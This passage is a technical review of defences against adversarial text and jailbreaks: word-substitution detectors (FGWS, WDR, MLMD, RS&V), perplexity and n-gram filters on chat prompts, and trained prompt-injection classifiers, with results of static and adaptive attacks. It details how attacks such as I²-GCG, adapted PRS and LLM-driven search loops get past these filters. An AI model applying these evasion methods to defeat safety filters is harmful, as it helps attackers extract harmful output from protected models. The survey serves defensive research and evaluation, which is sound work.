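After a word-swap attack, the classifier's wrong label usually depends on a few substituted words. Reversing or altering those substitutions tends to restore the correct label, whereas an ordinary text keeps its label through most small changes. Four detectors published between 2020 and 2023 use this difference. Each runs the classifier on altered copies of the incoming text and checks how the output changes.

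### FGWS: replacing rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on IMDB reviews, the words it took out had a mean log frequency of 6.9 in the training data, and the words it put in had 4.4. That is roughly 1,000 occurrences against 80. Their detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), tries to reverse such swaps:

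1. Find every word whose log frequency is below a threshold δ.
2. Collect synonyms for each from WordNet, a dictionary database, and from the nearest words in a set of word vectors. Swap in the most frequent one if it is more common than the word already there.
3. Flag the text if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ, where X is the incoming text, X′ the rewritten one, and f(·)_y the classifier's confidence in the label y that it gave to X.

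In one example, RoBERTa labels the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changes "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label becomes negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS classes both new words as rare and happens to replace them with the original "smart" and "sweet", which cuts confidence in the negative label to 0.1%. This fall is about eleven times the threshold of γ = 0.05 that Rusert (2025) used for FGWS in *RedHerring Attack*.

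Mozes and colleagues chose δ by how well FGWS caught a simple attack that picks words at random and replaces each with its most damaging synonym. They set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. On IMDB with RoBERTa, it caught 92.0% of the texts from that attack, 81.5% of those from a genetic search and 76.4% of those from PWWS, while flagging 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On SST-2, a set of one-sentence film reviews, it caught 65.6% of the PWWS texts and flagged 11.4% of unaltered ones.

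### WDR: removing one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measure how much the label depends on each word. They replace word x_i with an "unknown word" marker and compute the word-level differential reaction:

WDR(x_i) = f(x∖x_i)_{y*} − max_{y≠y*} f(x∖x_i)_y.

Here f gives the classifier's logits, its raw scores before conversion to probabilities, and y* is the label of the complete text. The value is positive if the label stays the same without the word and negative if it changes.

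Their example is a harsh review that calls a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attack replaces "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then labels the review positive. Without "tough", the logit for "positive" is −1.50 and the logit for "negative" is 2.14, so the reaction is −3.64. Without "silly", the reaction is −2.75. Removing an untouched word such as "realized" gives a reaction of 2.43. Removing "worst" from the original review still gives a reaction of 3.43.

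The detector sorts these values, pads the list to a fixed length and passes it to XGBoost, an ensemble of small decision trees. It flags the text if the predicted probability of an attack exceeds 0.5. Mosca and colleagues trained the ensemble on 1,500 IMDB reviews and 1,500 versions altered by PWWS. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. The score was 92.1 against PWWS and, without retraining, 94.2 against TextFooler and 88.0 against BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacement words.

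FGWS scored only 65.6 against BAE and caught half of the altered reviews, even though BAE is not designed to evade it. BAE probably just proposes more common words than a thesaurus does, which suggests that FGWS depends on particular attacks substituting rare words.

WDR works less well on short texts. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of one-line reviews, its F1 score against PWWS fell to 74.1, because the classifier's prediction for a genuine one-line review can also depend on a single word.

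### MLMD: masking and refilling

Masked language model-based detection (MLMD), from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, hides each word in turn and has RoBERTa propose the three likeliest words for the gap. A text of n words therefore yields 3n refilled versions. The detector computes the share that keep the original label,

S = (1/3n) · Σ_i Σ_j 1[z(u_ij) = z(x)],

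where z is the classifier's label and u_ij is the version with the j-th proposal in position i. A text is suspicious if S falls below a threshold τ.

Suppose the classifier labels the altered review "The film was laughable and I would watch it again" negative. Its ten words give 30 refilled versions. RoBERTa might replace "laughable" with "great", "good" and "funny", all of which restore the positive label. If no other refill changes the label, S = 27/30 = 0.9, only slightly below the values around 1 that are typical of ordinary texts. The detector works better when refills elsewhere also flip the label, as they often will if the text is only just over the classifier's decision boundary. TextFooler tends to leave texts there because it stops at the first flip, and Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason it is relatively easy to detect. Their detection accuracy against TextFooler was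 98.3% for a BERT classifier on AG's News, a four-topic news dataset.

They choose τ to maximise detection accuracy on a mixture of normal and adversarial texts, without tying it to one attack. They test against PWWS, TextFooler and two attacks that introduce misspellings, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. None of the four takes its replacements from a masked language model, as BAE and BERT-Attack do. Such replacements would be a harder test, because RoBERTa may well predict the planted word when filling the gap.

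MLMD needs 645 extra runs of the classifier to check an average IMDB review, which has 215 words. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about 195 by masking only the 30% of words with the largest gradients. In most of the 48 settings tested, the F1 score fell by no more than half a point.

### RS&V: random synonyms and a vote

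*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) describes RS&V, which makes 25 copies of the text and replaces a fixed share of the words in each with random synonyms (60% on AG's News and 80% on IMDB). It never replaces the most frequent 2% of words in the vocabulary, because replacing them hurts accuracy on genuine texts without weakening attacks. It then adds up the classifier's logits over the copies and takes the label with the highest total. RS&V uses no confidence threshold. It flags the text if this voted label differs from the classifier's label for the original text, and returns the voted label instead.

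In one example, TextFooler alters a news item about security flaws in web browsers, and the label changes from science and technology (99.0% confidence) to world news (54.2%). It makes swaps such as "features" to "hallmarks" and "flaw" to "weakness". The random synonyms undo some of these swaps in some copies and introduce odd wording in others, including a flaw that "blue users at risk". The vote still returns science and technology, with 93.6% confidence.

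RS&V needs no training, but Wang and colleagues chose its substitution rate, number of copies and list of protected words by testing it against TextFooler on AG's News, with Word-CNN, a small convolutional network, as the classifier.

### Detection rates against static attacks

The figures below are F1 scores for a BERT classifier on IMDB. The first three rows come from the 2023 MLMD paper and the last from the RS&V paper, where FGWS scored 88.2 and 93.2.

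| Detector | Flags a text if | Tuned on | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | confidence falls by more than γ | a simple synonym attack | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| WDR | tree ensemble's probability exceeds 0.5 | PWWS | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| MLMD | too few refills keep the label | mixed normal and adversarial texts | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| RS&V | voted label differs from the original label | TextFooler | 95.4 | 97.2 |

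These scores come from test sets in which about half of the texts are adversarial, so they are a much poorer guide to performance where attacks are rare. At its default threshold, WDR caught 95.2% of the adversarial texts made with PWWS in one IMDB test and flagged 10.5% of genuine reviews. If 100 out of 10,000 incoming reviews were adversarial, it would flag about 95 of them along with about 1,040 genuine ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises the share of attacks caught to 98.4%, but also raises the share of genuine reviews flagged to nearly 18%.

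All of the attacks in these comparisons were static, aimed at the bare classifier alone.

### FGWS and RS&V with the detector in the loop

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that could query the detection module. Five attacks searched against the Word-CNN classifier and the detector together on AG's News. PWWS and TextFooler are synonym searches, GA is a genetic search, PSO moves a population of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far, and HLA is a decision-based attack. Wang and colleagues left out DISP, an older detector, because running its extra models inside the search took too much computation.

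The figures are classification accuracy after the detector has corrected the texts it flags. Without an attack, the classifier reaches 92.1%.

| Attack | No detector | FGWS, static | FGWS, detector-aware | RS&V, static | RS&V, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
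| TextFooler | 24.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| Average | 36.8% | 77.1% | 47.6% | 86.0% | 84.8% |

(The paper gives the undefended figure for TextFooler as 24.8% in one place and 34.8% in another. Only the lower number fits its reported average.)

FGWS lost about 30 points, nearly three quarters of its gain over the bare classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because attackers can easily bypass FGWS by using only high-frequency words, which it does not change. They do not report the word frequencies of the successful attacks, but the explanation fits how the detector works.

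Mozes and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In preliminary experiments, they allowed attacks to use only substitutes as frequent as the original words, and found that the attacks became much weaker because they had fewer candidates. But this restriction was tighter than a real attacker needs. To evade FGWS, it is enough for the new word's frequency to be above δ, or for the confidence to fall by less than γ when FGWS replaces the word. The two results are compatible, since the attacks in the table were still about 11 points weaker with FGWS than without it.

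### Does randomness protect RS&V?

RS&V lost only 1.2 points on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that its uncertainty at each iteration makes it harder for the attacker to find good local minima. If they are right, the result is a warning sign, because this is the stochastic form of obfuscated gradients, which Athalye and colleagues described for images.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which here means scoring each candidate swap by its average over many runs of the detector. Wang and colleagues describe no such averaging, and their attacks seem to have acted on a single random run for each query, as if the detector were deterministic. HLA even did 1.3 points worse when it could query RS&V than when it could not. A competent detector-aware attacker should never do worse, because it can always fall back on the static attack's text. The difference is within the noise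 for a test of about 1,000 texts, but it hardly suggests that the attack made good use of its access.

The paper does not separate the effect of randomness from a more favourable explanation. RS&V returns the voted label whether or not it matches the original label, so in this test it was a voting classifier, and the attacker had to change the vote itself to beat it. On AG's News, each word outside the protected list has at least a 60% chance of being replaced in a given copy. A planted word therefore survives in at most 40% of copies, and two planted words survive together in at most about 16%. The attack has to work on copies that have lost most of its edits. This could be real robustness, which averaging would not remove.

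An averaged attack would show how much each explanation contributes. Repeating the detector-aware test with more copies per vote would also show this, because it reduces the noise in the attacker's search while changing the voted classifier little. If accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, that would suggest the noise was providing the protection. Wang and colleagues varied the number of copies only against ordinary TextFooler. The averaged attack is feasible because Word-CNN is a small network. Averaging 20 runs of 25 copies takes 500 classifier calls per candidate, or half a million for a search over 1,000 candidates.

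A better attack would also choose words that keep their effect after RS&V's substitutions. RS&V never replaces the most frequent words, so if an attacker planted one of these, it would stay in every copy. A word whose synonyms also push towards the wrong label would keep much of its effect after replacement. The five attacks could have found such words only by chance, through noisy feedback. The RS&V result is better evidence than a static test, but it comes from one small classifier on one dataset, the same pair that Wang and colleagues used to choose the detector's settings.

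### WDR and MLMD

There appears to be no published test of WDR or MLMD against an attacker who queries the detector while trying to evade it. Mosca and colleagues call evaluating detectors against adaptive attacks a priority for their future work, and they expect defences like theirs to lead to attacks that do not rely on a few words to change the logits. Such an attack would not need gradients, so the tree ensemble would not prevent it. In the review above, removing either "tough" or "silly" restores the correct label. If the attacker swapped enough additional words that removing any one word left the wrong label in place, every reaction would be positive, as in most genuine texts. Nobody has measured how many more words the attacker would have to alter.

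The closest experiment is Rusert's, which queries the detector for the opposite purpose. The attack adds words that make the detector flag a text while the classifier still labels it correctly, so that human moderators lose time and stop trusting the flags. The attacker sees the labels and confidence scores of both models. BERT suggests words to insert next to the most important ones, and the search prioritises those that trigger the detector without changing the classifier's label. On average, the attack reduced the share of texts that the detector correctly treated as genuine by 39 points for WDR and 62 for FGWS. On Rotten Tomatoes, WDR then accepted only 6 to 16% of them, depending on the classifier. Retraining WDR on these texts only raised the figure from 11.0% to 16.4% for a RoBERTa classifier.

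These false alarms show that a simple greedy search can use WDR's score to change that score substantially. They don't show that an attacker can evade WDR, because fooling the classifier while avoiding detection is harder than raising false alarms. Rusert's proposed fix could also make evasion easier. It ignores the detector when the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off, which worked best at about 0.9. On AG's News, this raised FGWS's accuracy on the false-alarm texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but an attacker who keeps swapping words until the classifier gives the wrong label more than 90% confidence would bypass the detector.

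Only an argument supports MLMD's robustness to adaptive attacks. The 2023 paper reasons that a masked language model has learned what normal text looks like, and that adversarial texts lie outside it. An attacker would need a text that the refilling leaves essentially unchanged, which conflicts with the attacker's goal, so adaptive attacks should be much harder or fail. The 2025 paper repeats this argument almost unchanged, again without an experiment. PixelDefend relied on a similar theory for images and did not withstand BPDA. The theory is also doubtful for text, because "laughable" is a normal word in a film review and the classifier may be wrong about many normal sentences.

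The extra computation is not prohibitive. Running MLMD on every query that TextFooler makes for an average IMDB review would bring the total to about 730,000 classifier calls, plus 244,000 calls to RoBERTa. The number of classifier calls is about three times the number of exact checks GCG makes for one suffix, but the classifier is a much smaller model. The attacker could avoid most of the calls by running the detector only on candidates that already fool the classifier.

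Newer detectors have not closed this gap. *RTD-Guard* (2026) assumes an attacker who uses query-based word-level attacks such as TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. The attacker's stated goal is to make the classifier err while preserving the text's meaning, and does not include evading the detector.

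## Perplexity filters for prompts

Perplexity filters, which screen the prompts of chat models for gibberish, have been tested against several attackers trying to evade them, unlike most detectors of word substitutions. The filters held up surprisingly well in 2023, but stronger attacks got past them in 2025.

A language model can detect GCG's gibberish suffixes without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number.

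### The plain filter and the windowed filter

For a prompt x of n tokens, the log perplexity is the average of the negative log probabilities:

log PPL(x) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

A perplexity of 20 means that the language model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. The plain filter accepts the prompt if log PPL(x) < T, where T is a threshold that the defender sets in advance. The windowed filter takes the same average over each stretch W of w consecutive tokens, and accepts the prompt only if the worst stretch passes:

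max_W [ −(1/w) Σ_{i∈W} log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ] < T_w.

In an invented example, a fluent request has 40 tokens with an average negative log probability of 3 (a perplexity of about 20), and the attacker appends a 20-token suffix with an average of 9 (a perplexity of about 8,100). The average over the whole prompt is (40 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 60 = 5, so a plain filter with threshold T = 6 accepts it. A windowed filter with window length w = 10 and threshold T_w = 7 rejects it, because windows inside the suffix average 9.

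The plain filter would have caught the same suffix after a shorter request, because with only 10 fluent tokens in front, the average is 7. An attacker can therefore get past the plain filter by writing more ordinary text. Even if the defender lowers T to 4, a little over 100 fluent tokens are enough to hide this suffix.

Padding does not get an attack past the windowed filter, but a short suffix might. If the suffix has five tokens, every ten-token window that contains it also contains at least five ordinary tokens, so the highest average is 6, which passes. Lowering T_w to 5 would risk rejecting innocent prompts, because averages over ten tokens vary much more than averages over a whole prompt, and a surname or a line of code can push one window above the limit.

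### The 2023 tests

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters. They set T to the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had used for GCG, and set the windowed threshold the same way, using windows of ten tokens. Every harmful request without a suffix therefore passed, because the filter was meant to catch only the suffix and relied on the model's own training to handle the bare request.

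The filters stopped nearly all static attacks. Without a filter, GCG suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% to Guanaco, the two models the attack was optimised on. The plain filter stopped all of these prompts and let through 1% on one of the other three models. The windowed filter stopped every prompt on all five models.

The adaptive attack added perplexity to GCG's objective:

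L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl.

L_target is the usual loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply by agreeing, L_ppl is the perplexity of the attack string, and α sets the balance between them. Jain and colleagues tried six values of α from 0 to 1 on 100 requests. As α rose, the suffixes became more fluent and stopped working, and the success rate soon fell below that of the requests without a suffix. The largest usable value was 0.1. At that value, almost every prompt passed the plain filter but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the success rate was about the same as with no suffix.

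They then tried shorter suffixes, keeping α at 0.1:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Share passing the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

The 17% comes from the length experiment and differs slightly from the 20% above. The table averages attack success and filter passing separately, but an attacker needs a suffix that does both. For 10-token suffixes, the combined rate could have been at most 32%, even if every suffix that passed the filter had also worked on the model.

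On AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions, the plain filter wrongly rejected 6% of prompts and the windowed filter 9%, averaged over the five models. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% for ChatGLM to 16% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one benign prompt in ten. They suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defence such as paraphrasing, or using the flags to look for malicious users.

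### Why text might have been different

The adaptive result surprised them. With images, they would have expected an optimiser to succeed quickly on a combined objective of this kind, because small changes to thousands of pixels can usually satisfy both terms. But a 20-token suffix has only 20 places to change, and the tokens that lower the perplexity tend not to be the ones that produce the jailbreak.

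Jain and colleagues also argued that a larger allowance for the attacker has a different effect in text than in images. If an image attacker may move further from the original, the search takes the same compute and can only do better. A longer suffix multiplies the number of possible strings, but GCG can still check only a fixed number of them, so the 20-token suffix it finds may be worse than the 10-token one, as it was in the table. Long suffixes are also easier to catch because they fill whole windows.

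They concluded from this only that filters for text were still worth studying. In computer vision, simple optimisers beat such filters and there was little left to learn from studying them, but the available text optimisers could not beat even a perplexity filter. They also expected that filters might be more useful in practice than in a white-box test, because commercial systems usually keep their weights secret. They did not claim that the filter was secure. They wrote that the weakness of text optimisers might disappear soon or might persist, and that a much better optimiser would put language models in roughly the same position as image classifiers.

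This was a reasonable reading in 2023, but the experiment could not show whether prompts that are fluent enough to pass the filter and able to break the model are rare, or whether they are common and GCG is bad at finding them.

### I²-GCG: the same budget, spent better

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026). Their attack, I²-GCG, builds on an earlier improvement of GCG. Their main test used the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter that Alon and Kamfonas proposed in 2023. The attacker could append 20 tokens and had full access to the model and the filter.

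For each request, the search works as follows.

1. Start from the suffix found for the previous request. The first request starts from a fixed placeholder.
2. Make 512 candidates, each with a single position of the suffix changed to a token drawn from the vocabulary.
3. Run each candidate through the complete defended system and compute the loss on the target opening.
4. Continue from the candidate with the lowest loss, for at most 500 steps.

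The search has the same overall form as GCG, but there are several differences in how it scores and proposes candidates.

The first is the end-to-end objective. Jain and colleagues had written the attacker's goal as a weighted sum of two losses. Chen and colleagues treat the filter and the model as one function f and minimise

L(f(x_adv)) subject to D(x, x_adv) ≤ d,

where D measures the change to the prompt and d is the number of tokens the attacker may use. There is no weight to tune. If the filter blocks a candidate, the system does not produce the target opening, so that candidate is useless however well it works on the bare model.

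Another problem with the weighted-sum loss of Jain and colleagues is that it keeps rewarding lower perplexity after the prompt has passed the filter. The attacker needs a perplexity just under the threshold, and with only 20 tokens to choose, reducing it further leaves less freedom to optimise the jailbreak. Carlini and Wagner had already avoided this problem for images with a penalty that vanishes once the detector accepts the input.

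The second difference is exact token matching. The search works on tokens, but the attacker submits text, which the model's tokeniser splits again. If the search settles on "play" followed by "ing", the tokeniser may read the text as the single token "playing", so the model receives a sequence that the attacker never tested. An extra space between the request and the suffix can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues wrote separate code for each model so that the tokens in the search were identical to those at inference.

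Third, a filter that only accepts or rejects prompts has no useful gradient, so GCG chooses its shortlist without regard to the filter. The shortlist may therefore consist largely of tokens that get the prompt blocked. Random proposals avoid that bias and save a forward and a backward pass at each step.

Chen and colleagues removed these features one at a time. They ran each version for 100 steps on the same 50 AdvBench requests, with three random seeds:

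| Version of the attack | Steps | Attack success rate | Range over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 88.0% | 86–90% |
| Optimised on the bare model only | 100 | 8.0% | 0–22% |
| Without exact token matching | 100 | 9.3% | 4–16% |
| Same starting suffix for every request | 100 | 36.0% | 30–46% |
| With gradient shortlist | 100 | 42.7% | 4–82% |
| Full attack | up to 500 | 99.3% | 98–100% |

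The 8.0% row is for a static attack. Anyone who ran only that attack would conclude that the filter stops more than nine attacks in ten. The row without token matching is more worrying for evaluators. That attacker knows about the filter and optimises through it, but fails almost as badly because of a mismatch in how the text is split into tokens, and an evaluator could mistake this failure for a strong defence.

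The result in the gradient row is less certain. Its success rate was 4% with one seed and 82% with another, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable, although the average over all three seeds is clearly below the reference.

The full attack makes 256,000 checks per request over 500 steps, the same number as standard GCG, so its success does not come from a larger budget. The reference version used a fifth of that, 51,200 checks, which took about 11 minutes per request on one graphics card. It reused suffixes from earlier requests, though, and an attacker with only one request would have none to reuse. Without reused suffixes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time in 100 steps.

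### Other deterministic defences

Chen and colleagues also ran I²-GCG against three defences that add text to the prompt. ICD puts examples of refused requests in front of it, Self-reminder reminds the model to answer responsibly, and PAT adds a string of tokens that the defender has optimised in advance. None of them has a random step. They tested these three defences and the perplexity filter on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Under attack, the defended model refused 0% of requests in eleven of the twelve combinations and 2% in the other.

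The results are very different for the static version of the same attack, which Chen and colleagues call their black-box setting. Against the replayed suffixes, the perplexity filter kept the refusal rate at 98% on Vicuna, 70% on Llama-2 and 100% on Llama-3.

Even static attacks sometimes got through the filter. With it in place, Vicuna refused only 24% of requests carrying suffixes from MAC, a GCG variant. The filter also made no difference to an attack that puts examples of a compliant assistant, written in ordinary language, before the request, because a perplexity filter has nothing to detect in fluent text, whatever its threshold. With or without the filter, Vicuna refused 66% of those prompts and Llama-3 refused 86%.

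These percentages depend on a crude judge. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of ten listed refusal phrases, so a rambling or useless reply counts too. The 99.3% is therefore how often the model did not refuse, and the rate of harmful answers may be lower. Jain and colleagues used the same kind of judge. Comparisons within the table above are not affected, because the same judge scored every row.

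Chen and colleagues point out that real attackers usually know less than the attacker they assume, so a filter that fails against a white-box attack may still be useful in practice. Their attack was also far less effective against defences with a random step, and they consider it a poor measure of those defences' robustness.

Together with the 2023 experiment, the ablation strongly suggests that the filter had worked because the attack was weak, rather than because the filter was strong. Fluent enough jailbreaks existed for nearly every request, but GCG with a weighted loss had mostly missed them. The two tests differ, however, because Chen and colleagues attacked a filter that scores the whole prompt, while the windowed filter was the one that had stopped Jain and colleagues. Jain and colleagues had also got past the whole-prompt filter, though with suffixes that no longer had much effect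 on the model.

### The windowed filter under a stronger attack

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, attacked the windowed filter too. They used PRS, a method from Andriushchenko and colleagues that wraps the request in a fixed template and improves a suffix by random search. On 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with the windowed filter. The same prompts also passed a filter on the whole prompt.

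The filter therefore reduced attack success by nearly a third, far short of the near-total protection of 2023. Some of the difference comes from the threshold. Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to pass 99.9% of ordinary instructions, whereas the windowed filter of 2023 rejected about 9% of them. A stricter threshold would have stopped more of the PRS prompts, but it would also have rejected more ordinary instructions, which Jain and colleagues had already called untenable.

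The filter also made the attack require more computation, because the attacker had to compute the language model's perplexity for every candidate. The median rose from 3.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations to 2.3 × 10¹⁷, about seven times as many. Jain and colleagues would count this in the filter's favour. Boreiko and colleagues think it gives a false sense of security, since a defence can look robust merely because the researchers who tested it ran out of computing time. Even the higher figure is modest, since hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about four minutes at full speed.

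### Counting pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues wanted a rule for comparing attacks fairly. Some attacks append gibberish and others use natural-sounding persuasion, and their creators report different combinations of success rate, fluency, length and running time. A perplexity limit would apply one standard to all of them, but perplexity depends on the language model that computes it. If each target model scores its own prompts, a prompt may be within the limit for one model and over it for another. The scoring model is also a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it, and it is hard to explain why it assigns a particular string a low probability.

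They replaced the neural network with a table of counts. From about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts, they counted how often each token follows each other token. The probability of token w_n after token w_{n−1} is

P(w_n | w_{n−1}) = C(w_{n−1}, w_n) / C(w_{n−1}),

where C is the number of occurrences. They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is

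PPL₂ = ( ∏_{n=2}^{8} 1 / P(w_n | w_{n−1}) )^{1/7}.

A prompt is allowed if this value stays below 38,276 in every window. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows of natural text would pass, and 99.9% of prompts in a separate set of ordinary instructions also passed.

Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a thousand and a very strange pair one in a billion. A window with one strange pair and six ordinary ones has a perplexity of 10^(27/7), or about 7,200, and passes. With two strange pairs and five ordinary ones, the perplexity is 10^(33/7), or about 52,000, and the prompt fails. The filter thus accepts text with an occasional odd combination, such as a new brand name, and rejects text with frequent ones.

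Counting longer sequences worked worse because most sequences of three or more tokens are missing even from a trillion tokens of text, so a missing sequence could be either gibberish or an unusual but normal phrase. A window length of eight best separated natural text from 95 published GCG suffixes, none of which passed.

This filter checks only pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a sentence can pass it without making sense. Its simplicity is an advantage for comparing attacks. The limit is the same for every target model, and anyone can see which pairs caused a prompt to fail. The check is a table lookup that needs no graphics card, so attackers can apply it to every candidate. In the experiment with Llama-2-7B, PRS also succeeded 62% of the time against this filter, with less than a quarter of the computation it needed against the windowed filter. If an attack on this filter fails, lack of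 computing time is therefore a less likely explanation.

The remaining rules are the same for all attacks. The attacker sends a single message and cannot write the beginning of the model's reply or remove the system prompt. Every model uses Llama-2's safety instructions as its system prompt. The attacker may have white-box access, though only GCG needs it among the attacks tested. Boreiko and colleagues also record the total number of arithmetic operations.

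### How far success falls under adapted attacks

Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to the filter, each time making it a hard constraint on candidates instead of a weighted penalty in the loss. GCG samples only from replacements that pass. PRS draws from the 100,000 most common token pairs and accepts a change only if it passes and lowers the loss. PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST were designed to produce fairly natural text, and they discard candidates that fail. PAIR has a language model rewrite the request, AutoDAN evolves a long passage in front of it, and BEAST builds a continuation token by token.

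They ran these on ten models with 300 harmful requests each. The judge, a language model trained for the purpose, agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 replies.

| Attack | Ten models, no filter | Ten models, adapted to filter | Llama-2-7B, no filter | Llama-2-7B, adapted to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
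| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The filter reduced the success of PRS and GCG to practically zero when the attacks were not adapted to it. With adaptation, PRS lost seven points on average and GCG four. Tests with I²-GCG showed nearly the same contrast between static and adaptive attacks, although they used a different judge and filter and the two sets of models only partly overlap.

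Once adapted, PRS was far more successful than the attacks that aim for fluency from the start, and GCG was still ahead of them on average. The fluent attacks lose little under the filter, but they had low success rates to begin with. These results also contradict the common view that filters make attacks with gibberish suffixes impractical and that fluent attacks are the main concern. The choice of attack matters a great deal, because most of these models would have looked fairly robust if Boreiko and colleagues had stopped at GCG, with its 24% success rate.

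The filter cut PRS's success rate from 95% to 80% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B. The difference may come from how often the unadapted attack used rare pairs. On Llama-2-7B, it relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens, which the adapted version had to replace with common ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it already used mostly common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that the newer model's developers trained it to resist gibberish, so the suffixes that still work are more natural. Any such training does not seem to have made the model harder to break, as Llama-2-7B was the most robust of the six Llama models under adapted PRS.

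Gemma-7B withstood PRS better than any other model, with an attack success rate of 46% before the filter and 45% after. The search soon made the target opening likely, but the model often refused right after it, so a low loss on the opening words does not always lead to a harmful answer.

A defender can get more protection by tightening the threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues set it so that 95% of eight-token windows of natural text passed, PRS could hardly exceed 25% success on Llama-2-7B in a test with 50 requests. A prompt usually contains many such windows, so the filter could reject well over 5% of ordinary prompts. Tighter thresholds did less against transferred attacks. Prompts generated under different thresholds still worked at a high rate on most of the larger models they tried, which included three GPT models.

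Even the loose threshold rejects many requests in some European languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into twelve languages and ran the filter on them. It rejected one request in English, but 69% in Finnish, 60% in Hungarian, 52% in Czech and Polish, 38% in French and 29% in German. It rejected almost none in Japanese, Korean and Chinese. They conclude that the filter generalises well on average, which seems generous. The problem matters little for comparing attacks in English, but a provider with French or Polish customers could not use this filter as it stands.

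## Trained prompt detectors and detectors with a hidden test

A perplexity filter detects only odd wording, so to catch fluent attacks developers usually train a classifier on examples of attacks, or give a language model a small task that it should fail if someone has tampered with the text. Most of these detectors target prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a chatbot reads on the user's behalf. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. An injected instruction may be harmless, such as a request to send an email, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection against prompt injection.

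### Classifiers trained on known attacks

The Protect AI detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small BERT-based classifiers fine-tuned on mixtures of ordinary prompts and known jailbreaks and injections. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary detector. These detectors run quickly. The version of PromptGuard that Nasr and colleagues tested has 86 million parameters, while one of the models it protected has 70 billion.

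False alarms are a serious problem even without an adaptive attacker. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a PromptGuard release on clean text from seven language tasks. The detector missed none of the injections in the paper's comparison, but it flagged between 60% and 100% of the clean texts, depending on the task. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a fine-tuned classifier of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants that handle email, calendars, bookings and payments. The classifier raised an alarm on 62% of ordinary user tasks.

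### Searching for a wording that works

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as one loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. GCG fits this description, and so does a person rewording a prompt by hand. Against the trained detectors, they used the version in which a language model proposes the wordings:

1. Propose. The model receives the attacker's goal and a sample of earlier attempts with their results, and writes new candidates, eight at a time.
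2. Score. The attacker runs each candidate through the complete defended system and records the assistant's output and actions, along with the detector's decision and confidence. A second language model condenses this into a score from 1 to 10.
3. Select. The program sorts candidates by length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps the best in each group, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.
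4. Update. The program stores the results and picks a mixture of strong and random attempts to show the proposing model next.

Nearly every early attempt fails, so an attacker who learned only whether each attempt had succeeded would be close to guessing at random. Nasr and colleagues also found the model's output probabilities unhelpful, so they gave the proposing model written feedback.

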